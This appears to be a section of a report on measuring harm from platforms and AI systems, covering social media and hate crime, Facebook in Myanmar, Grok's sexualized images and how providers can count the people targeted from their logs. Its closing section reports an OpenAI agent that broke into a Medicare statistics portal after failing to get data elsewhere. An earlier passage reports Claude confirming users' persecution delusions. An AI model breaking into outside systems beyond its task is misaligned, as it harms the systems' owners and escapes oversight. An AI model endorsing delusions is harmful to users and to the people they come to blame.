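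### Russia and the United States

Bursztyn, Egorov, Enikolopov and Petrova (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, found evidence of coordination in Russia too. They studied VK, a social network whose founder had been a student at St Petersburg State University. Many of VK's first users were his fellow students, so it caught on earlier in the cities they came from. They compared these cities with others that had sent students to the university a few years earlier or later, which should be similar except that VK caught on there later.

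More use of VK led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. The effect was larger for crimes with several perpetrators. Unlike the German study, the VK study found that social media also changed attitudes, making young and less educated people more xenophobic.

Müller and Schwarz (2023), in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, used a similar historical accident in the United States. Twitter attracted many early users at the 2007 South by Southwest festival, which affected how popular it later became in different counties. They found that counties with more Twitter use had a sizeable increase in anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries.

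These results fit together fairly well, but they are less independent than they look, since Müller and Schwarz worked on both German studies and the American one. *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) summarizes the earlier evidence for policymakers. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2026) cites that evidence but measures a drawback of moderation. It finds that removing toxic tweets distorts political discussion about as much as removing 4 of 67 topics at random. Neither paper repeats the German analysis. A replication by a separate team, with newer attacks and a different measure of exposure, would provide much stronger evidence than further citations.

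### Unrecorded attacks and unknown causes

Many refugees probably never report an attack, so the lists are incomplete. As with user reports, changes are more reliable than totals if the share recorded stays the same. For example, if attacks in an area fall from 200 to 180 after a new law, the true reduction is 10%.

| Share of attacks recorded | Recorded before | Recorded after | Apparent change |
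|---|---|---|---|
| 50% before and after | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| 50% before, 55% after | 100 | 99 | −1% |
| 50% before, 45% after | 100 | 81 | −19% |

The estimate of total attacks prevented is too low even in the first row, where it is 10 instead of 20. The percentage is also wrong in the other rows.

For the German law, Jiménez Durán and colleagues argue that the public debate about hate crime should have made victims more likely to report attacks, which would hide some of the reduction. A nationwide change in reporting wouldn't bias their comparison between municipalities, though a change that was larger in far-right areas could. Local internet outages are more worrying because they might stop witnesses from contacting a newspaper or a non-profit. An attack could then go unrecorded, and it would look as if the outage had prevented it. Checking whether the result holds when only police-recorded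 attacks are counted would help to rule this out.

Data about areas also can't show what caused any particular attack. If Facebook use raises the number of attacks from 100 to 110, nobody can say which 10 would not have happened without it. The attackers may not even have used Facebook, because a friend could have told them about a rumour circulating there. Müller and Schwarz argue that social media helps existing hatred to spread, not that it creates hatred out of nothing.

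Researchers can often measure harm without identifying which individual cases a system caused. Epidemiologists, for example, can estimate how many deaths air pollution causes without knowing which patients it killed. But such an estimate wouldn't settle a lawsuit like the one over Suzanne Adams's death, where the court has to decide what caused one killing.

### Facebook's recommendations and the Rohingya

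These studies mostly measure the effect of using a platform, not the effect of its *ranking algorithm*, the software that chooses which posts people see first. An outage removes the ranking along with private messages, groups and posts from friends, so if attacks fall, the loss of any of these could be the reason. NetzDG changed which posts platforms removed and may also have changed how they ranked the rest, but the study can't separate the two effects.

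A platform could test its ranking algorithm by changing it in half of a country for a year. At the German rate of about 1,560 incidents a year, we would expect 780 in each half. If the new algorithm prevented 10% of the incidents in its half, the difference would be 78. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 39, and more if attacks come in clusters. Even an experiment covering all of Germany might therefore fail to detect a 10% reduction in violence.

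Much of the evidence about recommendations and violence comes from investigations. The most serious case is Myanmar, where in August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. People who had never seen Facebook could lose their homes to soldiers and neighbours who had read hateful posts on it for years.

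The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and called the company's response "slow and ineffective". The mission did not establish how much violence the posts had caused and called for an independent examination of that question. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar.

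Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a consultancy, and published it in November 2018. According to Facebook's summary, BSR concluded that the company had not done enough before 2018 to keep people from using the platform to incite violence. Facebook agreed that it had failed to stop this abuse, but BSR didn't measure the effect of Facebook's recommendations.

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) drew on interviews with Rohingya refugees and leaked company documents. It concluded that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted hateful content and that the company had contributed substantially to the harm the Rohingya suffered. One leaked document concerned a video of Wirathu, a monk known for inciting hatred of Muslims. More than 70% of the video's views came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had been watching something else. This is strong evidence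 that Facebook's recommendations spread the video, but it doesn't show what viewers did after watching it.

Facebook's public metrics could not have shown whether the platform contributed to the harm in Myanmar. When the campaign began, the company did not publish regular figures on hate speech. Its first enforcement report, in May 2018, gave global totals, and it did not publish the prevalence of hate speech until late 2020. In August 2018, it removed 18 Facebook accounts, 52 pages and an Instagram account linked to Myanmar's military. A misuse count would record these as 71 removals and omit their combined following of almost 12 million.

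Facebook later said that in Myanmar it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2018, and that it found 63% of them before anyone reported them, up from 13% in late 2017. The increase suggests that its detection had improved a lot, though the percentage, like precision, leaves out the posts that Facebook missed.

The German method would have been hard to use in Myanmar because the security forces carried out many of the attacks, so official records of them were unreliable. A record of harm has to be independent of both the attackers and the platform.

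### Navigation apps

A navigation app such as Waze sends drivers down a side street to save them time, and the people who live there get the traffic, even if they have never opened the app. Linking this harm to the app's recommendations doesn't require showing that a recommendation persuaded someone to become violent.

*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem with two utility functions. The title stands for "protective optimization technologies", tools that people outside a system can use to protect themselves from it. The *provider's utility*, U(θ), is the value the company gets from running the system with settings θ, such as the number of cars it sends down a street. The *social utility*, B(θ), is the benefit to people and their environment, including non-users. The company doesn't know B exactly, so it works with its own version, B̂.

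Kulynych and colleagues imagine an unusually public-spirited company. It considers all the settings where it can't improve either its own utility or B̂ without making the other worse, and then picks the one with the highest B̂. Call this choice θ\*, and call the choice it would make if it knew the true social utility θ°. The externality is

ΔB = B(θ\*) − B(θ°)

and a negative value means that the system does harm. Even this company will harm non-users if it leaves them out of B̂.

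In an example with invented numbers, an app sends *x* cars an hour down a side street. Together, the drivers save 6*x* − 0.01*x*² minutes, because each extra car slows the shortcut. If the app maximizes only the drivers' savings, it will send 300 cars an hour. But the noise, danger and delay from each car harm residents as much as a loss of 3 minutes would.

| Cars an hour | Minutes saved by drivers | Cost to residents | Net benefit |
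|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 675 | 450 | 225 |
| 300 | 900 | 900 | 0 |

The true social utility is 3*x* − 0.01*x*², which is highest at 150 cars. So ΔB = 0 − 225 = −225 minutes an hour. The company's dashboard would show that sending 300 cars is a third better than sending 150, even though the extra cars reduce the true benefit to zero.

Kulynych and colleagues show that for certain kinds of utility function, the loss grows roughly with the square of the company's error. In this example, if each car's harm to the residents were equivalent to 1.5 minutes instead of 3, the loss would be about 56 minutes, a quarter as much. The loss from ignoring harm to non-users is therefore small when the harm is small, but it grows quickly as the harm increases. In practice, the main difficulty is deciding how many minutes a resident's sleep or safety is worth.

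Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* that Waze had no explicit way to get feedback from people who were affected by its routes but didn't use it. Some residents falsely reported road closures and heavy traffic on their own streets so that Waze would send drivers elsewhere. In the company's data, these would look like ordinary reports from drivers, or like misuse if anyone noticed they were false, so the company wouldn't learn from them that the residents objected to the traffic.

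A city can measure the traffic without the company's help by putting counters on the affected street and on a similar street that the app doesn't use, then comparing the counts before and after a routing change or during an outage. Traffic counters don't miss cars the way police records miss attacks, and cars are common enough that a few days of data may be plenty. But the counts don't show which drivers were following an app. To work out how many cars the app sent, the city would need to know when the routing changed or get the company's routing data.

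## Checking the metrics against one episode: Grok's sexualized images

Around New Year 2026, users of X were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and the chatbot's account posted the results as public replies. Because the replies were public, outsiders could count the images without xAI's help. Researchers and journalists had estimates within weeks, and we can compare those with what the company published at the time.

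### From the launch to the lawsuits

Grok's developer, then called xAI, also owned X. In August 2025 it added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's own website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* reports that only paying subscribers could use Grok's image tools on X until December 2025, when xAI opened them to everyone. Requests to undress people increased that month. On December 28, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualized images of two girls aged about 12 to 16. The image feature that led to most of the outcry launched the next day.

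On December 31, Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to January 8, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

X limited the feature to paying subscribers on January 8 or 9 (sources differ). The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that other users could still edit images after that. On January 14, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

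Lawsuits followed almost at once. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued on January 15. Three Tennessee teenagers sued in March, and two more women joined their suit in July. On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February. The states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Both cases are unresolved, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic as a separate violation, so even the penalty would not depend directly on how many people were depicted in Grok's sexualized images.

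### How many images there were

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8, and classified them with the help of an AI tool. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted an image as sexualized if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids.

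The sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, and 101 of them appeared to show children, according to the results in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The CCDH then scaled up:

4.62 million × 12,995 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 3.0 million sexualized images

4.62 million × 101 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 23,300 sexualized images of children

The first total has very little sampling error because the random sample is so large. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), gives 0.66 percentage points, or about 30,000 images either way.

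Mistakes by the classifier matter more than sampling error. The CCDH reported that its tool had an *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 95%. If both were 95%, false positives and false negatives would cancel out and the total would be right. But a tool with perfect recall and 90.5% precision has the same F1 score, and then the true total would be 2.7 million. If precision was perfect and recall was 90.5%, the true total would be 3.3 million. This range is ten times as wide as the sampling error. It may be too wide, because a CCDH spokesperson told SW Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed", and reviewers could have corrected the tool's mistakes.

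The estimate for children is less certain. It rests on only 101 images, so chance alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. It also depends on judging the age of the people shown. If the CCDH mistook one in 500 of the adults in the sexualized images for children, those errors would account for about a quarter of the 101. It could also have mistaken some older teenagers for adults.

Conger and colleagues estimated a much lower total of at least 1.8 million. They got their count of Grok's posts from Tweet Binder, an analytics company, and ran two AI models on 525,000 images from January 1 to 7, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content. People checked a selection of the results. The journalists estimated that sexualized images of women made up at least 41% of the total and applied that share to all nine days. They gave no margin of error but called the estimate conservative.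 With so many images, sampling error would be negligible if the journalists chose them at random, but they don't say they did.

The gap between 1.8 million and 3.0 million arises mostly because the Times counted only women, while the CCDH counted women, men and children. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH's total included almost 2 million images showing women. The CCDH's two extra days, its broad definition and the different classifiers could easily explain the remaining difference of less than 0.2 million.

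For a third analysis, the AI Forensics report *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok posted between December 25 and January 1 and had Google's Gemini model describe them. Of these images, 53% showed people in "minimal attire" such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got the same percentages.

| Analysis | Dates of images examined | Images examined | Share showing sexualized women |
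|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Dec 29 – Jan 8 | 20,000 | Just under 43% |
| Conger and colleagues | Jan 1 – 7 | 525,000 | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | Dec 25 – Jan 1 | 20,000 | About 43% |

The agreement is partly luck, because Bouchaud analyzed images mostly from before the surge and warns against generalizing from them. Still, three teams using different classifiers got nearly the same answer, so the totals are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of two or three.

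The estimates for children agree less well. Gemini classified 2% of Bouchaud's images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, but most of these people were not in minimal attire. A manual check found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. The CCDH's share was 0.5%. The dates and definitions differ, and either could explain the gap.

The unit of time is also easy to get wrong. Indicator reported in early January that the researcher Genevieve Oh had found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours. According to a Bloomberg headline cited by Common Sense Media (2026), Grok was generating thousands of "undressed" images per hour. The CCDH's total works out to about 11,000 an hour, so the hourly figure is far more plausible. A reader who relied on the daily figure would have underestimated the problem about 40-fold.

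All three analyses count images that look sexual, whether or not the person shown consented. The CCDH did not examine the prompts, so its total includes both edited photographs of real people and pictures of people who don't exist. It would also include bikini pictures that users requested of themselves.

None of them counts people, either. The number of images per person varies widely. One plaintiff in the case KQED covers found two altered images of himself, and another alleges at least six. Conger and colleagues mention Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that at its peak hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, an average of about 11 each. Dividing 3 million by 11 would give about 270,000 people, but there is no reason to think the average on X was similar.

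### What the company published

xAI and X publicized usage more readily than any other number. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, posted that the previous four days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but did not mention the images. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Musk also praised the growth in users.

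X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that it removed such content. Sherwood News reported that on January 14, Musk said he knew of no pictures of naked minors made by Grok and put the number at "literally zero". His statement is compatible with the CCDH's estimate of 23,300 sexualized images of children, because the CCDH's definition includes pictures of children who are not naked, such as a child in a bikini. However, Bouchaud's report, which AI Forensics published nine days before Musk's statement, describes a user who asked for a far more explicit edit of a teenager's photograph and got it.

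Here is what the standard metrics showed about Grok's images:

| Metric | Did it move? | When could the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | No published figure known | – |
| User reports | Several plaintiffs say they complained, but no published total known | – |
| Misuse count | No published figure known | – |
| Prevalence | No published figure known | – |
| Reports to the CyberTipline | Rose by 88% from December to January, according to Oregon | November 2026 |
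| Usage | Reached a record | January 6, 2026 |

Because of the blanks, anyone outside the company who wanted to know how bad things were in early January had to rely on AI Forensics, the CCDH and the press. The blanks don't establish an undercount or show that the company's internal numbers stayed flat. Its staff may have seen complaints and bans rise sharply.

Outsiders could also test refusals. Reuters gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama the same or nearly the same prompts it had given Grok, and all three declined to produce any images. A test like this can show that a safeguard is missing, but not how many people are taking advantage of that.

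AI Forensics had a better measure of changes on X, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire. It fell from about half to below 10% by January 13–14, which suggests that X had added some safeguards, as AI Forensics concluded. But this is a share of the images posted, not a refusal rate, so it could also have fallen because users made fewer such requests after the paywall and the bad publicity. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards.

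The best outside measure of removals comes from the CCDH's sample, which included 101 sexualized images of children. On January 15, at least a week after Grok had posted them, 29 were still publicly accessible on X, according to Holyrood. The CCDH found that even after a post was gone, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it, so a count of deleted posts would overstate how many images had been removed.

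#### The one safety number that moved

Oregon said in its complaint that xAI and X together sent 116,850 reports to the CyberTipline in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026 (reported in Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

If these figures are right, a deployment metric rose at the time of the episode, and may have risen because of it. But the reports cover every kind of suspected child exploitation on both services, and better detection or a lower threshold could also have raised the total. The extra 103,000 reports can't be matched with the CCDH's 23,300 images. The public learned of the increase ten months later, from a lawsuit.

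Many of the reports may also have been of little use. According to Oregon, xAI has submitted more than 135,000 since 2025, but investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of them because the others lacked necessary information. The police commander in New Mexico had a similar complaint about Meta. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) notes that many companies leave out such information because the law doesn't require it.

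#### The company's reply

On the day Virginia and Oregon sued, the company said that people had made this material by breaking its terms of service and "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". In the statement, which Silverman quotes at length, the company says that it promptly tightened its protections when some people found ways to misuse the image tool earlier in the year, and that classifiers now screen every prompt and check every output. The company also says that it takes action against accounts and notifies law enforcement, but does not say how often.

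That description doesn't fit the early weeks very well, because AI Forensics found that simple requests worked without any workaround. The description may be more accurate for the abuse that continued after X added safeguards. Popular AI reported that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results when they tested Grok more recently, so the safeguards evidently work some of the time.

xAI has publicized one action against a user, a July 2026 lawsuit against a man it accuses of using Grok to generate sexualized images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). The lawsuit may deter others, but it is little evidence of the overall level of enforcement. The images in Bouchaud's sample alone came from 8,500 users, though many of those users asked for nothing sexual.

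### Who was in the pictures

Like Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, many of the people shown had accounts on X but were non-users of Grok. Bouchaud describes teenage girls who posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, such as a version of the picture as a ballerina. Other users then replied to the same post with sexual requests, which made the girls non-users for those requests even though they had used Grok themselves.

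Having an X account still affected who found out about the images. Three of the plaintiffs in KQED's report use X. A South Carolina woman posted a fully clothed photo on January 2 and discovered Grok's version the next day. A New Jersey man also found altered images of himself within a day, and an Ohio woman alleges that Grok posted at least six of her over two days. All three reported the images to X, so its count of user reports may include theirs. St. Clair also says she asked publicly and privately for images to be taken down and that xAI failed to remove them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

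The fourth plaintiff, called South Carolina Roe in the court papers, is not alleged to be an X user. She alleges that her father used Grok to alter images of her as a minor. She found out on February 26, when someone told her that he had been arrested on charges related to child sexual abuse material. Nobody had posted the images on X, so she could not have found or reported them there.

The Tennessee teenagers were in a similar position. Harrison Dupré reports that the images of one of them were made from yearbook and homecoming photos. Such photos can include pupils who don't use X. It is less certain which company's model made these images, because the amended complaint alleges that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on tools from Stability AI, another developer.

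No source estimates what share of the people shown had no account. The closest figure is from Bouchaud, who found that when users mentioned Grok in a reply, 97.5% were replying to someone else's post. This figure covers all requests, including ordinary questions, and the author of a post may not be the person in the photograph. For example, a man could post a picture of his neighbour, who has never used X, and a stranger could ask Grok to undress her. Bouchaud also found that only 6% of the images showed recognizable public figures, so most of the people were probably private individuals or minor influencers, who may or may not have had accounts.

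Researchers could get a closer estimate by tracing a random sample of the edits to the original photographs and checking whether each photograph came from the account of the person shown. They would still miss people who have an account but didn't post the picture themselves.

### What outsiders could not count

All the estimates of 1.8 to 3 million count only images that Grok's account posted on X, so they exclude the material in the most extreme allegation. The Wyoming woman known in court as Jane Doe 4 alleges that her stepfather used Grok to generate about 7,000 sexual images and videos of her from a single photograph taken when she was about 11. According to her complaint, the company sent the CyberTipline one tip about her, without any of the images or his IP address.

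If this is accurate, her case would add one to a count of tips, 7,000 to a count of images and nothing to the CCDH's estimate. No outsider except the company could have seen the images being made. Her stepfather allegedly traded them online, but a researcher sampling posts on X would not have found them.

Outsiders have only fragmentary evidence about private use of Grok. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with the chatbot and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It doesn't say how the conversations were sampled, so the finding can't be generalized to all private use. In June 2026, WIRED found sexualized images of famous women on Grok's website. The images disappeared after the magazine asked about them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Searches like this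 can miss victims who aren't public figures, because a journalist who thinks to look for a congresswoman's name would have no reason to look for a pupil in Tennessee.

Researchers can count even public posts only if the platform tolerates it or someone else can supply the data. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes how X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, into sexualized images on the platform. X also sued the CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study that had collected data from the platform. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the CCDH published its Grok estimate.

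Most image-editing tools don't post their output publicly. Morgan Dorfman, a mother in Pennsylvania, told Silverman that a boy at her daughter's high school had allegedly used an app called Movely to make sexualized videos of five girls. Her daughter found out when friends approached her at school. A sample of social media posts could have missed those videos, although the app's provider might have had a record of them.

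Stability AI releases models that people can download and run on their own computers, so even the developer generally can't see what users ask for. An outsider who wanted to know how many pupils such models had harmed would have to ask the pupils, and would still miss those who never found out.

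## Counting the people targeted in a provider's own logs

The provider of an image-editing app may have the most complete record of whom its users have targeted. Its logs can contain the original photograph, the request, the result, the account and the time, even if the user never posts the picture. But a log usually has one entry per request, so the provider has to work out how many different people those requests targeted.

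### From edits to people

For the hypothetical image editor, the conversion has three steps:

1. Label who would bear the harm from each suspicious edit: the user, the person shown, someone else, or nobody in particular.
2. Group the edits aimed at the same person. Software can compare faces in photographs. In text, a model can look for a name, or for a description such as "my ex-girlfriend" that recurs in one account.
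3. For each person, record the number of edits, the number of accounts that made them, the dates, and the severity of the worst one.

The label in step 1, which records who would bear the harm, can prevent false alarms. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) report in *Clio* that safety classifiers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, often wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés. They suggest that the personal details may look like an attempt to track someone. Most of these users were presumably writing about themselves, and the label would separate them from a user compiling a file on an ex.

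Grouping requests by the person they target can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. Jane Doe's ex-boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to write pseudo-clinical reports about her. One such report might look like a clumsy attempt at self-help, but dozens about the same woman look like an obsession.

Suppose that the editor's 20,000 sexualizing edits are distributed like this:

| Edits of the same person | People | Total edits |
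|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 900 | 9,000 |
| 80 | 100 | 8,000 |
| All | 4,000 | 20,000 |

If the provider prevented every abusive edit of the 100 most targeted people, the number of abusive edits would fall by 40% but the number of people targeted would fall by only 2.5%. If it instead prevented half of the one-off edits, 1,500 fewer people would be targeted, but the number of abusive edits would fall by only 7.5%. The provider should publish both numbers, because someone who appears in 80 fake pictures may be in much more danger than someone who appears in one.

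Matching errors can make the count of people too high or too low. If the software compares photographs instead of faces, a boy who uses five photos of one classmate appears to have five victims. If it compares faces too loosely, it may count two sisters as one person.

Face matching also creates sensitive data, because the provider has to build an index of people whom someone has sexualized. Most of them don't know about it, and a leak could expose them all. Unlike users, they never accepted the provider's privacy policy. The provider can reduce the risk by comparing only the edits that a classifier has flagged, storing random codes instead of names, and deleting the index once it has the totals. But if it deletes the index every month, someone targeted in both March and April will count as two people in the annual total.

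### How Clio analyses conversations

Anthropic built Clio so that its staff could study chat logs without reading the conversations. A model summarizes each conversation, for example by describing what the user asked for. Software then turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar meanings into clusters. A model titles and describes each cluster, and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that staff can browse.

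Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered those topics with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio protects privacy at four points. The model leaves private details out of both the conversation summaries and the cluster descriptions. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

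These protections make it nearly impossible to count the people targeted. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reproduces Clio's instructions for summarizing a conversation, which require the model to leave out names and all other proper nouns. If ten accounts wrote about the same woman, the summaries would not show that she was the same person.

The minimum cluster size is an even bigger problem, because a rule that protects small groups of users also hides harm concentrated on one non-user. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cluster too small to keep. A man's 200 conversations about his ex-wife from one account would meet that minimum but fail the separate minimum for the number of accounts.

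For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the size thresholds and the final audit, and links the results to accounts. Only a small number of authorized staff can see these results. Tamkin and colleagues describe finding a network of accounts that generated spam for search engines, another that generated explicit role-play, and people who resold access to Claude. In each case, Clio grouped the conversations or accounts by what the users were doing, not by whom it might hurt. Anthropic could in principle also group them by target, since its authorized staff can already reach the original conversations.

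### Newer methods

Some of Clio's successors offer stronger privacy. *Urania* (2025) uses *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that a published result would be almost as likely if any one record were missing from the data. A language model extracts keywords from the conversations, and the rest of the system clusters them and publishes counts in ways that satisfy the guarantee.

The usual way to publish a differentially private count is to add random noise. With a common method, the noise has a standard deviation of

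√2 × *s* ÷ ε

where *s* is the most that one protected person can change the count, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose the image editor's provider protects each person shown, so that *s* = 1, and sets ε to 1. The standard deviation is then about 1.4. This makes no practical difference to a national total of 3,000 pupils, but in a school with three victims, the published figure could easily be one or five. If the provider also wants to protect users, and one user can target up to 50 people, the standard deviation rises to about 71. The total would still be useful, but figures for single schools would be worthless.

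Other researchers have attacked Clio-style systems, and *CLIOPATRA* describes how to extract private information from the summaries these systems produce. *CanaryBench* (2026) gives the example of a summary that puts an email address next to a topic such as the side effects of anxiety medication. In a count of targets, a similar leak could reveal a victim's name next to what someone did to her. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) argues that unusual wording can identify people even in redacted conversations, so providers have to limit who can see the logs and how much they keep.

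The most detailed published results come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used Clio to study how often Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A cheap model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In tests, the screening kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this standard is lenient, because a model could meet it while rating every severe case as moderate.

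Claude showed severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than average, so user feedback would have misled the provider.

The study measured only harm to users, although many of the conversations also concerned other people. The beliefs at risk of distortion were most often about what someone else was thinking. In one cluster, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, with relatives and colleagues among the supposed conspirators. Suzanne Adams's estate describes something similar in her son's chats with ChatGPT. A study like this could have counted those chats without recording any harm to her.

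Sharma and colleagues could have recorded whom each false belief was about, at least by relationship, such as "mother" or "neighbour". That would have shown how often a chatbot turns users against people close to them. They still could not have counted the people targeted, because privacy restrictions limited them to one transcript at a time. Their screening also removed users with clearly malicious intent, so a stalker who stated his plans would not appear in the results.

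*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes using even less personal data by scoring only the chatbot's responses. This may be enough to detect a chatbot endorsing a delusion, but often only the user's messages make clear who is at risk. The paper also suggests testing classifiers on synthetic or public conversations, so that staff don't have to read private ones routinely, but warns that the calibration may not carry over to real traffic. A provider that wants to estimate the number of victims therefore has to check some real logs.

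### Estimating the total from two samples

Suppose the image editor's classifier flags 200,000 of the 1 billion edits in a month. The flagged edits include 18,000 abusive ones, and the classifier misses another 2,000. Of these figures, reviewers know only the number of flagged edits.

The reviewers could label a random sample of all edits, but they would need about 5 million to get a reasonably precise estimate. *Stratified sampling* requires far fewer labels. The reviewers divide the edits into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately, taking a much larger share of the group where they expect to find abuse.

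| Stratum | Edits | Sample | Abusive edits found | Estimated abusive edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200,000 | 2,000 | 180 | 18,000 (about 15,500 to 20,500) |
| Not flagged | 999.8 million | 50,000 | 0 | 0 to about 60,000 |

In a labeled sample of 2,000 flagged edits, 9% are abusive, which suggests that about 18,000 of the 200,000 flagged edits are abusive. Because the sample is small, the margin of error is about 14% of that estimate.

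The sample of unflagged edits is 25 times as large but much less informative. Only one in 500,000 of these edits is abusive, so a sample of 50,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the reviewers can use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 60,000 of all the unflagged edits are abusive. The classifier actually catches 90% of abusive edits, but the reviewers can't rule out that it catches as few as 23%.

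The provider can lower this limit by ruling out edits that couldn't sexualize anyone. If 800 million edits involve no people, and software can identify these reliably, only 199.8 million unflagged edits remain. Finding no abuse in a sample of 50,000 of those would lower the limit to about 12,000 missed abusive edits. The provider could also check how many victim-reported edits the classifier had missed.

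Estimating the number of people takes one more calculation, because someone with 80 edits is much more likely to appear in the sample than someone with one. For each abusive edit in the flagged sample, reviewers count how many abusive edits among all those flagged show the same person. The sampled edit then counts as 1 divided by that number, so an edit of someone who appears ten times counts as 0.1. If the classifier misses edits at random, these fractions will add up to about 37 in the example. The sample is a hundredth of the flagged edits, so the estimate is 3,700 people, give or take about 1,000.

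The estimate includes 92.5% of the 4,000 people, even though the classifier catches only 90% of the edits, because it is unlikely to miss all ten edits of the same person. But the misses may not be random. If the classifier works badly on people with dark skin or in religious dress, it could miss every edit of some victims, and the estimate would leave out a group that may already be at higher risk.

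### Logs of agents, and the Medicare portal

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as visiting websites and running commands, to complete a task. Its log can show what it did to other people's computers, so the provider can group entries by the owner of the affected system.

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, failed to get non-public data from one government agency. It then broke into a statistics portal that another agency, Services Australia, runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

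A target-based log entry for this incident might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outside system | Medicare Statistics Reporting Service |
| Owner | Services Australia |
| Actions | Ran instructions on the server, read parts of program files and settings, listed files, wrote a small test file |
| People whose records the agent accessed | None found |
| Date of access | June 19 (June 18 in the US) |
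| Date found | By August 12 |
| Date the owner was told | September 10 |

The usual deployment metrics would not have included this breach, because OpenAI was running the agent in training and evaluation, where there was no outside user to complain and no account to ban. The company had records of the agent's actions but didn't find the breach in them for almost eight weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI began reviewing earlier activity after a separate July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days to protect privacy, it might never have found the breach.

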